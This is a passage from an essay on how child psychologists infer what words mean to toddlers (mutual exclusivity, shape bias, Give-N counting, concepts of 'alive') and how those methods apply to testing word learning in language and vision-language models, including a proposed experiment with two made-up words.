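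After the delivery agent agrees that Burundi is north of Rwanda, the user might test whether it believes this by asking again in a new conversation. If the answer is "south", the trained model still has its old tendency, but the agent in the first conversation may have changed its mind. To find out, the user has to go back to that conversation and see where the agent sends the next lorry.

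## How researchers tell what a child means by a word

Two-year-olds are as hard to interpret as the delivery agent. They use many words correctly, but they can't define them or give reliable judgements about language. Psychologists have therefore developed ways to work out what a word means to a child from what she does with it. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, suggests using such methods on language models. However, the methods were designed for children and rely on what we know about children.

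### Right word, wrong meaning

A toddler who points at the family labrador and says "dog" is right. If she also says "dog" when she sees a cat, a cow and a horse, the word covers more for her than for her parents. Psychologists call this overextension. Someone who heard her talk only about the labrador would have no reason to suspect it. The opposite error, underextension, is even easier to miss, because a child who says "dog" only about the labrador is right every time she uses the word.

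*Logical word learning* shows how long a wrong meaning can stay hidden. It describes a computer model that learns words for relatives from examples. After about five examples, the model applied "uncle" to everyone in the parents' generation, and after 14, only to the men in that generation. By about 33 examples, it seemed to use the word as an adult would, but its possible rules still included some that would have given wrong answers in a different family. It settled on the right rule after about 45.

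Overextension doesn't always mean a child has an unusual concept. As *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction* points out, a toddler may call a fox a dog because she has no word for foxes. A psychologist can check by showing her a fox and a dog together and asking for the dog. If she reliably picks the dog, she only lacked a word for foxes.

This check works because children usually understand more words than they say. In *Lexical development of noun and predicate comprehension and production in isiZulu*, Zulu children between 25 and 36 months old did better at understanding words than at producing them. But children can also produce correct sentences of a kind they don't fully understand. According to *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions in Dutch Child Language*, English-speaking two-year-olds are surprisingly consistent at putting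 their own words in the right order, yet they may take "The car is pushing the cow" to mean that the cow is pushing the car.

### Teaching a made-up word

Psychologists rarely know what a child has already heard people say about dogs. They can avoid this problem by teaching her a word she has never heard.

In 1978, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett taught children "chromium" as a name for olive green. *Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2010) describes the procedure. A preschool teacher pointed out two trays that differed only in colour and asked a child for "the chromium tray, not the red one". Every child brought the right tray, but this is weak evidence that they understood the word, because "not the red one" was enough to identify the tray. About a week later, a different adult tested whether the child understood "chromium". In the larger of the two studies, the researchers had recorded how each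 child named and sorted colours before the lesson, and they also asked the children whether "chromium" was a colour. They repeated the lesson and the tests some weeks later.

More than half the children remembered something about the word six to ten weeks after hearing it a few times, and all of those children knew it named a colour. But by the end, only 2 of 34 children used it for olive green and nothing else. Some thought it meant green in general, and others grouped it with "brown" and "grey". Still others forgot the word but stopped calling olive green "green" or "brown", and said they didn't know its name. Most of these children had learned part of the meaning, and asking only whether they knew the word would have missed this.

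Researchers can also use made-up words to check a test. Three-year-olds sometimes add water to a container when an adult asks them to make it have less, which suggests that they think "less" means more. But children also added water when Carey asked them to make it so that there was "tiv" water. They can't have believed that "tiv" meant more, since they had never heard the word. Three-year-olds may just add water in this situation when they don't understand the request.

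In experiments from 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied how children extend a new word to other objects. They showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, called it, for example, a "dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. According to Macmillan's *Shape bias*, children most often chose an object of the same shape, even if it differed in size or surface texture.

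Children who did this might think that "dax" means anything of that shape. Or they might think that it names a kind of thing, and use shape as a clue to its kind. Two further findings favour the second explanation. In *How specific is the shape bias*, three-year-olds also went by shape when the experimenter gave no name and asked for another object of the same kind. In *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Word Meanings*, two-year-olds who learned a word for a non-solid substance extended it to more of the same substance, whatever its shape, which they should not have done if they thought that new words were names for shapes.

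### One object with a name and one without

Suppose an experimenter puts a ball and a whisk in front of a child who knows the word "ball" but has no word for the whisk, and says, "Show me the dax." Most children choose the whisk. Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel, who used this task in 1988, proposed that children at first assume that each object has only one name, which they called mutual exclusivity.

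*The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 48 papers. In the standard version of the task, typically developing children chose the unnamed object much more often than chance, by an average of 1.37 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. The effect grows with age. In one experiment, 14-month-olds tended to choose the familiar object, 16-month-olds chose at random, and 17-month-olds tended to choose the new one. The effect is also weaker in children who are learning more than one language, who hear two names for many things.

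Lewis and colleagues then tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet. When the children heard a new word, they chose the unnamed object 84% of the time. When they heard the familiar object's name, they chose that object 89% of the time, so their choices depended on the word and not simply on a liking for new things.

It is less clear why children choose the whisk. They may assume that objects have only one name, or they may have noticed that this is usually so. Or they may reason that an adult who wanted the ball would have said "ball". All three explanations predict the same choice, so the standard task can't distinguish between them.

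Choosing the whisk doesn't show that the child has learned a word either. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson, in which young children generally chose the right object but did poorly when asked about the same word five minutes later. They had worked out what the speaker wanted at that moment, which is easier than learning what "dax" means.

### Asking for five fish

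Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" and point at one toy for each word. In studies published in 1990 and 1992, Karen Wynn found that children who can do this may still understand little about what the number words mean. She asked children for a particular number of toys from a pile. If a child handed over the wrong number, the experimenter could ask the child to count them and fix the mistake.

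Condry and Spelke (2008) report that at two and a half, most children gave one toy when asked for one and a handful when asked for any other number. They gave no more for "four" than for "two", although they had just used both words in counting. Such children know that "three" is more than one, but not how many it is. Carey reports that they can pick out the card with three fish when the other card has one, but choose at random when the other card has two.

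Children typically stay at this stage for six to eight months before they learn what "two" means. They learn "three" some months later, and then work out that they can count to produce any number they are asked for. In Wynn's studies, the children who counted out the toys were mostly over three and a half years old.

Wynn's test is harder to pass by a trick than the question "How many toys are there?" *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre and colleagues, 2006) describes children who answer "How many?" by repeating the last word of their count, even when they have skipped toys or said the numbers in the wrong order. This rule gives the right answer whenever the count is correct, but it doesn't help a child decide when to stop taking fish from a pile.

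Lucky guesses are also less of a problem. Suppose a child who doesn't understand "five" is equally likely to take any number of fish from two to nine. She has a one in eight chance of taking five, and only about a 4% chance of doing so at least twice in three attempts. If the experimenter asked her to choose between two cards instead, she would have a 50% chance of being right at least twice in three attempts by guessing.

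Even so, whether a child passes depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses. *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 210 studies with over 15,000 children. Some researchers said that a child understood counting if she could correctly give up to four objects, while others required six or ten. Some children can give five objects correctly but fail at six or seven, so the choice of threshold can change whether they pass.

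Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found a more serious problem. In *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (2012), they tested 84 children who had passed by Wynn's criteria. Many did not know which of two numbers in their counting range was larger, or that each number is one more than the number before it. So a child might count out eight fish correctly without knowing that eight is more than six. The children seemed to learn these facts number by number, starting with the very small ones, and those who could count higher generally knew more.

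An earlier study had suggested that children who pass understand that the next number means one more. Sarnecka and Wright (2013) explain that its evidence was about five and six, whereas Davidson, Eng and Barner found less understanding of larger numbers, such as 25. The results are compatible, but the second shows that the children had not yet grasped a rule that covers every number.

Le, Schneider and Barner (2025), in *The Development of Cardinal Extension*, found another gap. They showed children groups of animals, with one hat for each animal, then hid the animals. Many children who had passed a version of Wynn's test counted the bunnies' hats to work out how many bunnies there were, but some did not. In a second experiment, children who could apply the number word for one group to an equal group often also applied it when the groups differed by one. These children seemed to think that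 "the same number" meant roughly the same number.

So people can also pass a standard test of a concept with only partial understanding. This counts against treating Wynn's test as a keystone, at least for the whole concept of number. Passing it still marks a real advance, since children who pass do better on related tasks than children who fail. These results also support Rule and Piantadosi (2025), who argue in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* against the idea that people either have a concept or lack it.

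### Is the sun alive?

In 1929 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported that children under six or seven often say that the sun, the wind, cars or bicycles are alive. Other researchers have found the same many times. One child said that buttons are alive because they hold your trousers up.

Taken literally, the child's statement expresses a false belief about the sun. On a more charitable reading, she means something different by "alive", perhaps that the sun is active, and in that sense she may be right. Carey argued for a version of the second reading. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (2000), Carey says it is unlikely that preschoolers who insist that cars are alive have an adult concept of life and are merely mistaken about cars.

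One answer about the sun can't settle this, but the two readings predict different answers to other questions.

| Further question | Adult concept, false belief about the sun | Different concept, close to "active, real and present" |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the sun alive? | It was born, it grows, or it will die | It moves, or it keeps us warm |
| What things are not alive? | Stones, tables and chairs | Dead people, monsters and pictures |
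| Is a chair alive or dead? | Neither, because it never lived | She picks one |
| Is a tree alive? | Yes | No, because it doesn't do anything |
| What if she learns that the sun is only hot gas? | She changes her mind about the sun | She still says it is alive, because it still moves and shines |

An eight-year-old who has heard that stars are born and die might well give the answers in the middle column. She would have a false belief about the sun, which a short explanation could correct.

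Preschoolers' answers are mostly closer to the last column. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), Carey reports that when she asked them for examples of things that are not alive, they named George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters and fairies, but not tables or chairs. Dead people may simply come to mind first, but other evidence supports the same interpretation. In a 1940 study, researchers told children that a cat is alive but is dead if it gets run over, and then asked whether a car was alive or dead. Adults find this question strange because a car can't be dead. The children answered just as other children did when asked Piaget's question, which offered the choice between "alive" and "not alive". This is weak evidence on its own, since children may go along with any choice an adult offers them.

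Carey's conversations with her daughter Eliza are the most revealing evidence, because nobody suggested the answers. At about three and a half, Eliza said that her toy bear was dead, wondered how that could be, and decided that it was in between alive and dead because it sometimes moved. A little later she asked, "Isn't it funny – statues aren't alive but you can still see them?" She explained that her grandfather was dead and you couldn't see him.

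A false belief about statues can't easily explain Eliza's puzzlement, because she was right that statues are not alive and that she couldn't see her grandfather. She seems to have been puzzled because she had one idea where adults have two, being dead and never having lived. If statues and her grandfather are "not alive" in the same sense, it is odd that only statues are visible. Carey concludes that a preschooler who says the sun is alive is deciding whether it is active, real and present, or else dead, imaginary or absent, which is not the question adults think they have asked.

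Eliza was only one child, and her mother had a theory about children's concepts. But Carey also drew on interviews with many children and on tasks that did not use the word "alive". In some tasks, the children sorted things into groups. In others, they learned that one thing had a property and judged which other things had it too. Whenever Carey found that a word meant something different to children than to adults, these tasks also showed a difference in the concept. This makes it less likely that the children had the adult concept of life and merely attached the wrong word to it.

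Carey used a similar argument about the history of science. She and Marianne Wiser studied seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who had one notion of heat where we distinguish heat from temperature. The experimenters never tried to measure the two separately, and their "degree of heat" sometimes matched our temperature and sometimes our amount of heat. This is evidence that they lacked the two separate concepts, rather than having both and wrongly believing that heat and temperature always rise and fall together. A researcher has to look at how a thinker uses an idea across many problems to tell a false belief from a different concept.

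Differences like this can go unnoticed for years. The psychologist Barbara Dosher doubted Carey's claim that preschoolers have a different concept of a baby, so she asked her four-year-old whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and added that dogs, cows and cats have babies too. When she asked about worms, he paused for a long time and then said that worms have "short worms". He explained that babies are small, helpless creatures that need bigger ones to look after them, and that short worms are no more helpless than long ones. His earlier answers had all fitted the adult concept, so the difference became clear only when she asked about worms.

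Rochel Gelman and colleagues give the main objection in *What preschoolers know about animate and inanimate objects*. They point out that Piaget asked about the sun, the moon, rivers and the wind, which young children know little about, and they present evidence that three-year-olds know a lot about how animate things differ from inanimate ones. This is a good reason not to rely on answers about the sun, but it is a weaker objection to Carey's argument. Eliza's puzzle about statues did not involve unfamiliar objects, and Carey agrees that preschoolers distinguish things that act by themselves from things that have to be pushed. She claims that they do not yet use "alive" to mark this distinction, or the biological one that adults draw.

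Changes in children's answers as they grow up also support Carey. Preschoolers think of plants as more like rocks than animals, but by about age ten children group plants and animals together as living things. They also come to see death as a breakdown of the body, and to understand that all animals eat, breathe and have young. A child who had only corrected a false belief about the sun would have no reason to change her mind about plants, death and worms. The evidence therefore suggests that most of the preschoolers Carey describes have a different concept, though she accepts that such differences come in degrees.

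### What these inferences take for granted

Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, estimate that the two- and three-year-olds in one collection of recordings had heard 10 to 20 million words. Those words were unlikely to include "dax", so a child who extends it to new objects can't be repeating something she has heard. Researchers are less sure about familiar words, because nobody has a complete record of what any one child has heard, and some psychologists argue that much of young children's correct speech consists of memorised phrases.

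Researchers also assume that children see and hear the world much as adults do. This assumption is easier to notice when the subject is an animal. *Word Generalization by a Dog* reports a study that taught a border collie made-up names for objects. The dog extended the names to objects of the same size after a short period of training, and to objects of the same texture after a longer one, but not to objects of the same shape. His ability to fetch the right toy by name therefore did not show that he grouped toys as a child would.

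The tests also depend on children being likely to make only a few kinds of mistake. A child who gives the right number of fish up to six could, in principle, think that the numbers start again after twelve. Rips and colleagues (2006) argue that learning the first few number words doesn't determine which idea of "next number" a child has. Experimenters seldom test for such strange ideas, because they have watched thousands of children learn to count and know which mistakes are common. Even so, researchers had used Wynn's test for about twenty years before Davidson, Eng and Barner showed how much children who passed it might still not know.

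Finally, researchers trust a conclusion more when different methods support it. English-speaking children learn to form plurals by the age of two. The best-known test of this ability asks for the plural of a made-up word such as "wug", and children do not reliably pass it until first grade, at about six. A researcher who used only that test would conclude that children learn plurals about four years later than they do. Agreement between tests is most convincing when the tests have different weaknesses, so that a child could not pass them all with a single trick.

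## Word-learning experiments on models

Researchers have given models many of the tasks that psychologists designed for children. The results are easy to misapply, because "model" covers very different subjects, and a finding about one kind may not hold for the others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* that large models are typically trained on 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as any person could take in. Small models trained on child-sized input may have been trained on only a few million words, all of them known to the models' makers. Some models of both sizes also take in images, so an experimenter can show them an object, such as a whisk.

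### Asking for the dax

In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) gave the mutual exclusivity task to large models that take images as input. They made pictures of rooms containing a familiar toy, such as a dog, and an object with no name, and asked, "Where is the dax?" The models answered by marking part of the picture. A design program generated most of the 64 new objects. The researchers changed which made-up word went with which object between runs, so no model could have learned the pairing in training.

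The researchers counted only trials on which a model could also find the familiar toy. They scored each model as

(N − K) / (N + K)

where N is how often it marked the new object and K is how often it marked a familiar one. A score of 1 means that it always chose the new object, and −1 that it always chose a familiar one.

With one familiar toy in the room, CogVLM scored 0.47, the highest of the six models. That means when it chose either the toy or the new object, it chose the new object about 74% of the time, compared with 84% for the two- and three-year-olds who did the task on a tablet. F-LMM scored 0.26, and the other four models scored close to zero.

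When Thai and colleagues added a second familiar toy, the average score fell from 0.09 to −0.37. Guessing would produce most of this drop, though they treat it as a sharp decline. A model that marks one of three objects at random will mark a familiar one twice as often as the new one, which gives a score of −0.33. On average, then, the models were not far from guessing in either version. CogVLM still preferred the new object, since its score of 0.05 was well above the guessing score.

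Gemini 2.0 Flash marked nothing on nearly 90% of trials. It may have been unable to work out which object was the dax, or it may have looked for something it had already learned to call a dax and found nothing. A child can assume that an adult who asks for a dax has put one in front of her, but Gemini may not have made this assumption. Another result favours the second explanation. In rooms with two new objects, Gemini's correct answers rose from about 2% to 29% when the researchers added a description of where things stood, including the dax. The description helped Gemini choose, but it also indicated that there was a dax to find.

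Every model also did better when the prompt listed a dog, a cat and a dax as the contents of the room. This makes the task much easier because it shows that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which children have to work out for themselves.

### What else is a dax?

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with people in *Would you still call this Dax?* They chose 30 familiar things, 30 mixtures (such as a boar crossed with a toaster) and 30 objects unlike anything in the world. They gave each a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. They then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps, for example by changing the colour, deforming the shape or removing parts, which produced 19,176 images. Five models and 30 adults saw originals beside altered versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same name.

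People and models agreed well about which changes matter. Adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, and changing the colour made little difference. But the models gave higher ratings than people did after large changes. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, which means they disagreed that the name still applied, while most models' ratings were between 4 and 6.

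In a child, this would look like overextension. In at least one model, some of it came from a tendency to agree. The researchers showed Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different things and asked the same question. It most often answered 3, but 30% of the time it answered 6, which means "agree". So when this model accepts a badly deformed blomwich, we learn little about what it takes the word to mean. The researchers did not run this check on the other four models, whose overextension may be more genuine. It would help to show each model two objects and ask which is the blomwich, as psychologists do with a toddler who calls a fox a dog.

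By the last step, people also rated altered versions of the new objects two points lower, on average, than altered versions of familiar ones. The models rated both about the same. People know enough about chairs to recognise one that has lost a leg, but with a new object they have little to go on except its appearance. The models seem to have relied on appearance in both cases.

In another task, the models saw a picture with its new name and then captioned an altered version. They used the new names least for familiar things, often writing "chair" instead of "blomwich". Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity. However, the prompt asked for the name that best described the picture, so a model that had learned "blomwich" could still reasonably answer "chair".

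In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether models apply a new word by shape or by colour. They photographed toy blocks themselves, so the pictures could not be in any training data. Given that a green cube is a dax and a yellow sphere is a fep, the models had to say what a yellow cube is. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o tended to go by shape, as children do, and did so more strongly in this task with photographs than with written descriptions.

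Models given descriptions relied more on shape when the shape came before the colour. An experimenter who used only one word order could therefore misjudge what the model took "dax" to mean. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat whatever comes first as more important, as people sometimes do. That would make the shift reasonable, but they did not test the idea.

All these results come from large models that process images, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different gap in large models tested on text alone. English speakers say "the sleeping child" but not "the asleep child", and in a 2011 experiment, adults extended this restriction to made-up adjectives that resembled "asleep". Large models, including GPT-5.4, followed the restriction for real words but not for made-up ones. They could, however,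 work out what a made-up noun meant from the sentences before it. They may learn a new word's meaning more easily than the limits on its use, or they may not have detected the resemblance between the made-up adjectives and "asleep".

### Small models that only read

A text-only model can't see a ball and a whisk, so *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) turns the task into sentences. The model reads that there is a ball and a cup, then "that is a ball", then the unfinished sentence "this is a". If it keeps track of the two objects, "cup" should become more likely and "ball" less likely.

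Cacioli trained 45 small models on about 4 million words of speech to American children. The models differed in size and length of training, but in every group, on 85% to 100% of items, naming an object such as a ball made its name more likely to come next. The effect was weakest in the largest models with the most training, where the name became about 1.8 times as likely, compared with over 4 times in some smaller models.

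This was sensible to learn from the training text, because adults talking to children repeat themselves. Each of the nine nouns in the test had about a 36% chance of appearing again within three sentences, while sentences containing two of the nouns made up only 0.06% of the text.

Cacioli's test differs slightly from the children's task. Both nouns are familiar, and a reader expects "cup" because "this" contrasts with "that", not because each object can have only one name. But mutual exclusivity also requires distinguishing between two objects, and these models didn't do that.

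In a version with made-up words, some models at first seemed to show mutual exclusivity. Cacioli then removed the familiar object from the text. The effect should have disappeared, because nothing was left to exclude, but it grew from an average of 2.7 items out of 8 to 6.0. The made-up words were similar to each other inside the network, so the presence of one in the text made another more likely. Anyone who thinks a model has drawn an inference can check in the same way, by removing what the inference depends on and seeing whether the answer changes.

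These results don't show that a large text-only model would fail. Cacioli's biggest model had 33.5 million weights, and Llama 3 70B has about 2,000 times as many. Cacioli suggests that mutual exclusivity may require words to have something to refer to, but says much larger text-only models might still develop it.

Small language models can learn something about a new word from a few sentences that use it. Wang and colleagues trained models on 5.8 to 7.8 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child is exposed to in a year. They replaced many of the less common words in the training text with a placeholder, so that the models had to practise working out unknown words. They then tested the models on words kept out of training. Each model was given four sentences for each of four new words and had to pick which word belonged in another sentence. The models were right 72% of the time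 with one training text and 77% with the other, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78% on the same two tests.

A model can do well on this test by matching topics, because a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow, whatever the missing word means. Wang and colleagues prevented this in a second test, which used unrelated sentences and depended only on the new word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Llama was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After some extra training, it reached 83%. The training changed only the weights that represent the placeholder and the marker between sentences, so Llama probably had much of the ability already, and the original way of presenting the new word had hidden it.

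In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) studied the order in which small models learn ordinary words. Throughout training, they recorded the probability a model gave each word in places where the word occurred and in places where it didn't. The second measurement is roughly like checking whether a child overextends a word.

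The researchers counted a word as learned once the model's learning curve for it levelled off, and compared this with the age at which half of children say the word. Across nine ways of measuring learning and three collections of training text, no correlation was stronger than 0.31, positive or negative. On one common measure, a word's frequency accounted for 61% of the variation in when models learned it, compared with 0.4% for children. Children tend to learn words for concrete things early, but the models learned these words later than abstract words. Training on speech to children did not produce the most childlike order of learning, though that collection was also the smallest. So a small text-only model may use a word well without having learned it the way a child does.

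### Small models that see or hear

Mutual exclusivity does appear in some small models trained on pictures and speech. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025) trained models to match 13 spoken words with pictures. They then played a new word, such as "trumpet", and showed the models a picture of a trumpet and a picture of something familiar. Models trained on one language chose the trumpet 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on two languages usually chose it less often, as bilingual children do, but a French and Dutch model tested in French chose it more often.

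Their explanation is that training pushes the familiar categories far apart in the network, so new sounds and new pictures both end up in the space between them, close to each other. If that is right, the behaviour can come from how a network arranges what it has learned, without any assumption or rule about names or any reasoning about what a speaker would have said. The experiment doesn't show that children do it this way.

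It also lacks a check that the tablet experiment with children included. When the models heard a familiar word, both pictures were familiar, so we can't tell from that test whether they simply favour new pictures. Calling the models "small" is also not quite accurate, because they used speech and image networks that other researchers had already trained on large collections.

Other researchers train models on video from cameras worn on children's heads. An earlier model learned to match words with objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings, and *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) found that models can also do this with recordings of other children. The task is difficult because most of what adults say, such as "Are you hungry?", doesn't name anything in view. In *GAVAGAI*, Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026) estimate that this is true of 74% of the content words in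 one child's recordings.

Pal and colleagues built a form of mutual exclusivity into training. Their model can leave a word unmatched to anything in the scene, and there is a limit on how many words can be matched to one object. On a test with four pictures to choose from, allowing unmatched words raised accuracy from 32% to 42%, and adding the limit raised it to 49%. When the researchers instead forced every word to match some object, accuracy fell to 28%. These results are good evidence that mutual exclusivity can help a learner, but not that models acquire it on their own, since the researchers built it in.

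Verbs are harder to learn from a picture, because a single image can't show opening or slicing. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on pictures from before and after an action, with a sentence about the action. Some models learned only to produce the sentence. Others spent half their training predicting one picture from the other and the sentence.

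With the best mixtures, models needed about 26% to 35% fewer training steps to reach the same stage of learning verbs, but only 4% to 13% fewer for nouns. They learned verbs like "slice", which describe a result, 19% to 29% sooner, but verbs like "lick", which describe a manner of acting, hardly any sooner. Two still pictures can show that a banana has been sliced, but not how a tongue moves.

The extra practice with pictures might have helped regardless of what the sentences said, so Ma and colleagues trained more models with the sentences shuffled among pictures that began with the same scene. When predicting a word, the original models depended more on the correct "after" picture than the models trained on shuffled sentences did, so they had learned something about which actions lead to which results. But the difference was about as large for "lick" as for "slice", which weakens the case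 that result verbs are special. The models also learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, many of them made with AI image tools, and Ma and colleagues do not claim to explain how children learn.

### Which assumptions carry over

When psychologists teach a toddler the made-up word "dax", they know the child has never heard it. A large model has almost certainly seen "dax" in decades of published experiments, and it is also the name of Germany's main share index. This earlier exposure may matter less than expected. *COMPS* (2022) taught older models facts about a "wug" or a "blicket", then replaced these words with random made-up ones, and the models' preferences stayed the same 80% of the time. Because the other 20% changed, it is safer to use words that nobody has published.

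Researchers can also check whether a word is new to a model by measuring how much teaching it the word improves its accuracy. *KoAGE* (2026) did this with real Korean words. Giving the models definitions raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words that appeared after the models' training ended, but by only 3.3 points for older words.

The experiment should be new to the subject too. Unlike a two-year-old, a large model may choose the whisk because its training text describes children doing so in experiments on mutual exclusivity. This is plausible, since several models mentioned Moore by name when they judged his sentences about rain. Using a new word doesn't prevent this if the rest of the set-up is famous. With small models, researchers can search the training text for both the word and the task.

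Psychologists also assume that a child can look at an object and decide for herself what matters about it. In a text-only experiment, someone has to describe the object first, choosing features such as shape and colour and the order in which to mention them. Varying the description helps, but the model still can't look at the object itself.

Young children can answer without speaking, by pointing or by looking longer at one picture than another. Marking part of an image is a fair substitute for pointing, provided the model is good at marking things it can name. Looking time has no real counterpart. The closest measure is the probability a model gives to each answer, but that depends on a prompt the researcher wrote, whereas a baby looks without being prompted.

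Psychologists can retest a child a week later to see whether she learned a word or only worked out what someone wanted at the time. A word that a model learns from a prompt is usually gone in the next conversation, but training can make it last. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trained a model on new words and then asked the model what they meant. One word made the model give wrong answers, and the model's description of the word included this effect.

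The table shows how far each method works with models.

| Method used with children | Text-only model | Model that sees images |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a new word and ask what else it covers | Works if the descriptions vary | Works with new pictures |
| Ask for the dax when one object has a name | Only an imitation in sentences | Works if the model knows that a dax is present |
| Ask for an example, like Wynn's fish | Works, and a program can often check the answer | Works, and the model can answer in words |
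| Test again after a week | Only if the model keeps notes or has had more training | The same |
| Measure looking time | No counterpart | No counterpart |

### What is easier with models

Models have some advantages over children as subjects. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) notes that researchers can test them on hundreds or thousands of cases, which would take far too long with infants. Researchers can also change one thing in a model's training and start again, which they can't do with a child. Ma and colleagues did this when they shuffled the sentences.

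A researcher can also ask a model each question in a fresh copy of the same conversation, so that earlier questions and answers don't affect later ones, as they might with a child who remembers them.

The large numbers can be misleading, though, because running one model a thousand times is more like asking one child a thousand questions than asking a thousand children one question each. To draw conclusions about models and new words in general, researchers need to test different models and many different words.

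### An experiment with two new words

Suppose a club lends out tools and keeps a log. Each entry lists the borrower, the person who returned the tool, and the clerk who wrote the entry. Each entry involves exactly two people, so one of them has two roles.

The experiment teaches two made-up words, called W and V here because printing the real ones could put them into future training text. An entry is a W if someone other than the borrower returned the tool, and a V if someone other than the clerk returned it. English has no ordinary word for either.

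| Borrowed the ladder | Brought it back | Wrote the entry | W? | V? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Ben | No | Yes |
| Ana | Ben | Ben | Yes | No |
| Ana | Ben | Ana | Yes | Yes |

To make the words, the researcher can follow *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (2024), which generated words with a program and then removed any that were too similar to English words or too different from them. She should make 40 pairs of words, search for each word online, and ask the model what it means before teaching it. For half the pairs, she should swap the two words' meanings.

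The lesson consists of 12 entries, four of each kind. Each entry is labelled for both words, but neither word is defined. The test uses 24 new entries, 12 of the first kind in the table and 12 of the second. In fresh copies of the conversation, she asks whether each entry is a W and whether it is a V. An entry counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that always says yes will score 0, and one that guesses will score about 6.

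A model can't score highly through simple association, because every name and tool appears equally often with each label. Every entry contains one name twice and another once, so counting repetitions doesn't help. The three facts come in varying order, so a name's position isn't a useful clue either. The right answers for W and V are always opposite in the test, so a model that favours some entries regardless of the question will get one of the two questions wrong.

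Three further tasks check whether the model can use the words more widely:

- It sorts entries about library books, with different verbs.
- It writes an entry that is a W but not a V, which a program can check.
- It learns that the club phones the borrower about every W, then decides whom to phone about a new entry.

The researcher also needs comparisons, so she asks the same questions before the lesson and asks about a third word that she never taught. In separate conversations, she shuffles the labels in the lesson or gives definitions instead of examples.

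| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| High score before the lesson | The words are not new, or the questions give the answers away |
| Near guessing after the examples, high after definitions | The model can apply the rules but did not work them out from these examples |
| Near guessing even after definitions | The entries may be too hard to follow, so the test says little about learning words |
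| The same answers for W and V | It may have found one rule, but has not learned which word the rule belongs to |
| Answers about the untaught word follow one of the rules | It applies a rule to any strange word |
| High score after the shuffled lesson | Something other than the labels is giving the answers away |
| High score for tools, near guessing for books | It learned something about these entries that does not extend to lending in general |
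| Good sorting, but mistakes in writing entries or phoning | It has part of the ability, like the children who knew only that "chromium" was a colour |
| High scores on every task, and near guessing before the lesson and after shuffling | It learned to use both words, at least for that conversation |

Leading models would probably achieve the last result, since even GPT-4 learned many simple rules for "wudsy". That would be good evidence that they had acquired two new concepts on the ability account, but weaker evidence on the representation account.

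The researcher could then test whether a model can retain the words beyond one conversation. She would train one copy of a small model on a few thousand entries that use W and V correctly, and another on the same entries with the labels shuffled. Then she would test both in new conversations, without the lesson in the prompt. If only the first copy did well, it must have learned the words from how the entries used them and stored them in its weights. If neither did, she could put the 12 labelled entries back in the prompt to see whether the model can learn the words for one conversation but not retain them.

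## Passing or failing a test for the wrong reason

A model that fails to learn W and V from the tool club's log may be unable to learn words from examples, or it may lose track of who borrowed the ladder. A model that passes may have learned both words, or it may have found a clue that the researcher overlooked. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular test of it. For example, a pupil who panics can fail a test despite having the competence, and one who copies her neighbour's answers can do well without it.

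Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, so one can apply the terms without first deciding whether a model knows anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Which conditions count as ideal is debatable, because almost any system would count as competent if they included a strong enough hint.

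### Lessons from a horse and some babies

Frank, who suggested using child psychologists' methods on models, compares the problem to meeting an alien intelligence. We would want to know whether the aliens had our concepts, understood other minds and could reason about cause and effect. Psychologists have been asking these questions about children for years.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed the idea in a 2025 talk, summarised in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She advises researchers to beware of seeing human qualities in machines, to test rival explanations of a result, and to vary the test items. She also recommends asking how a system gets its answers, separating competence from performance, and studying errors and negative results.

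Clever Hans, a German horse, shows why rival explanations matter. In 1904 he seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

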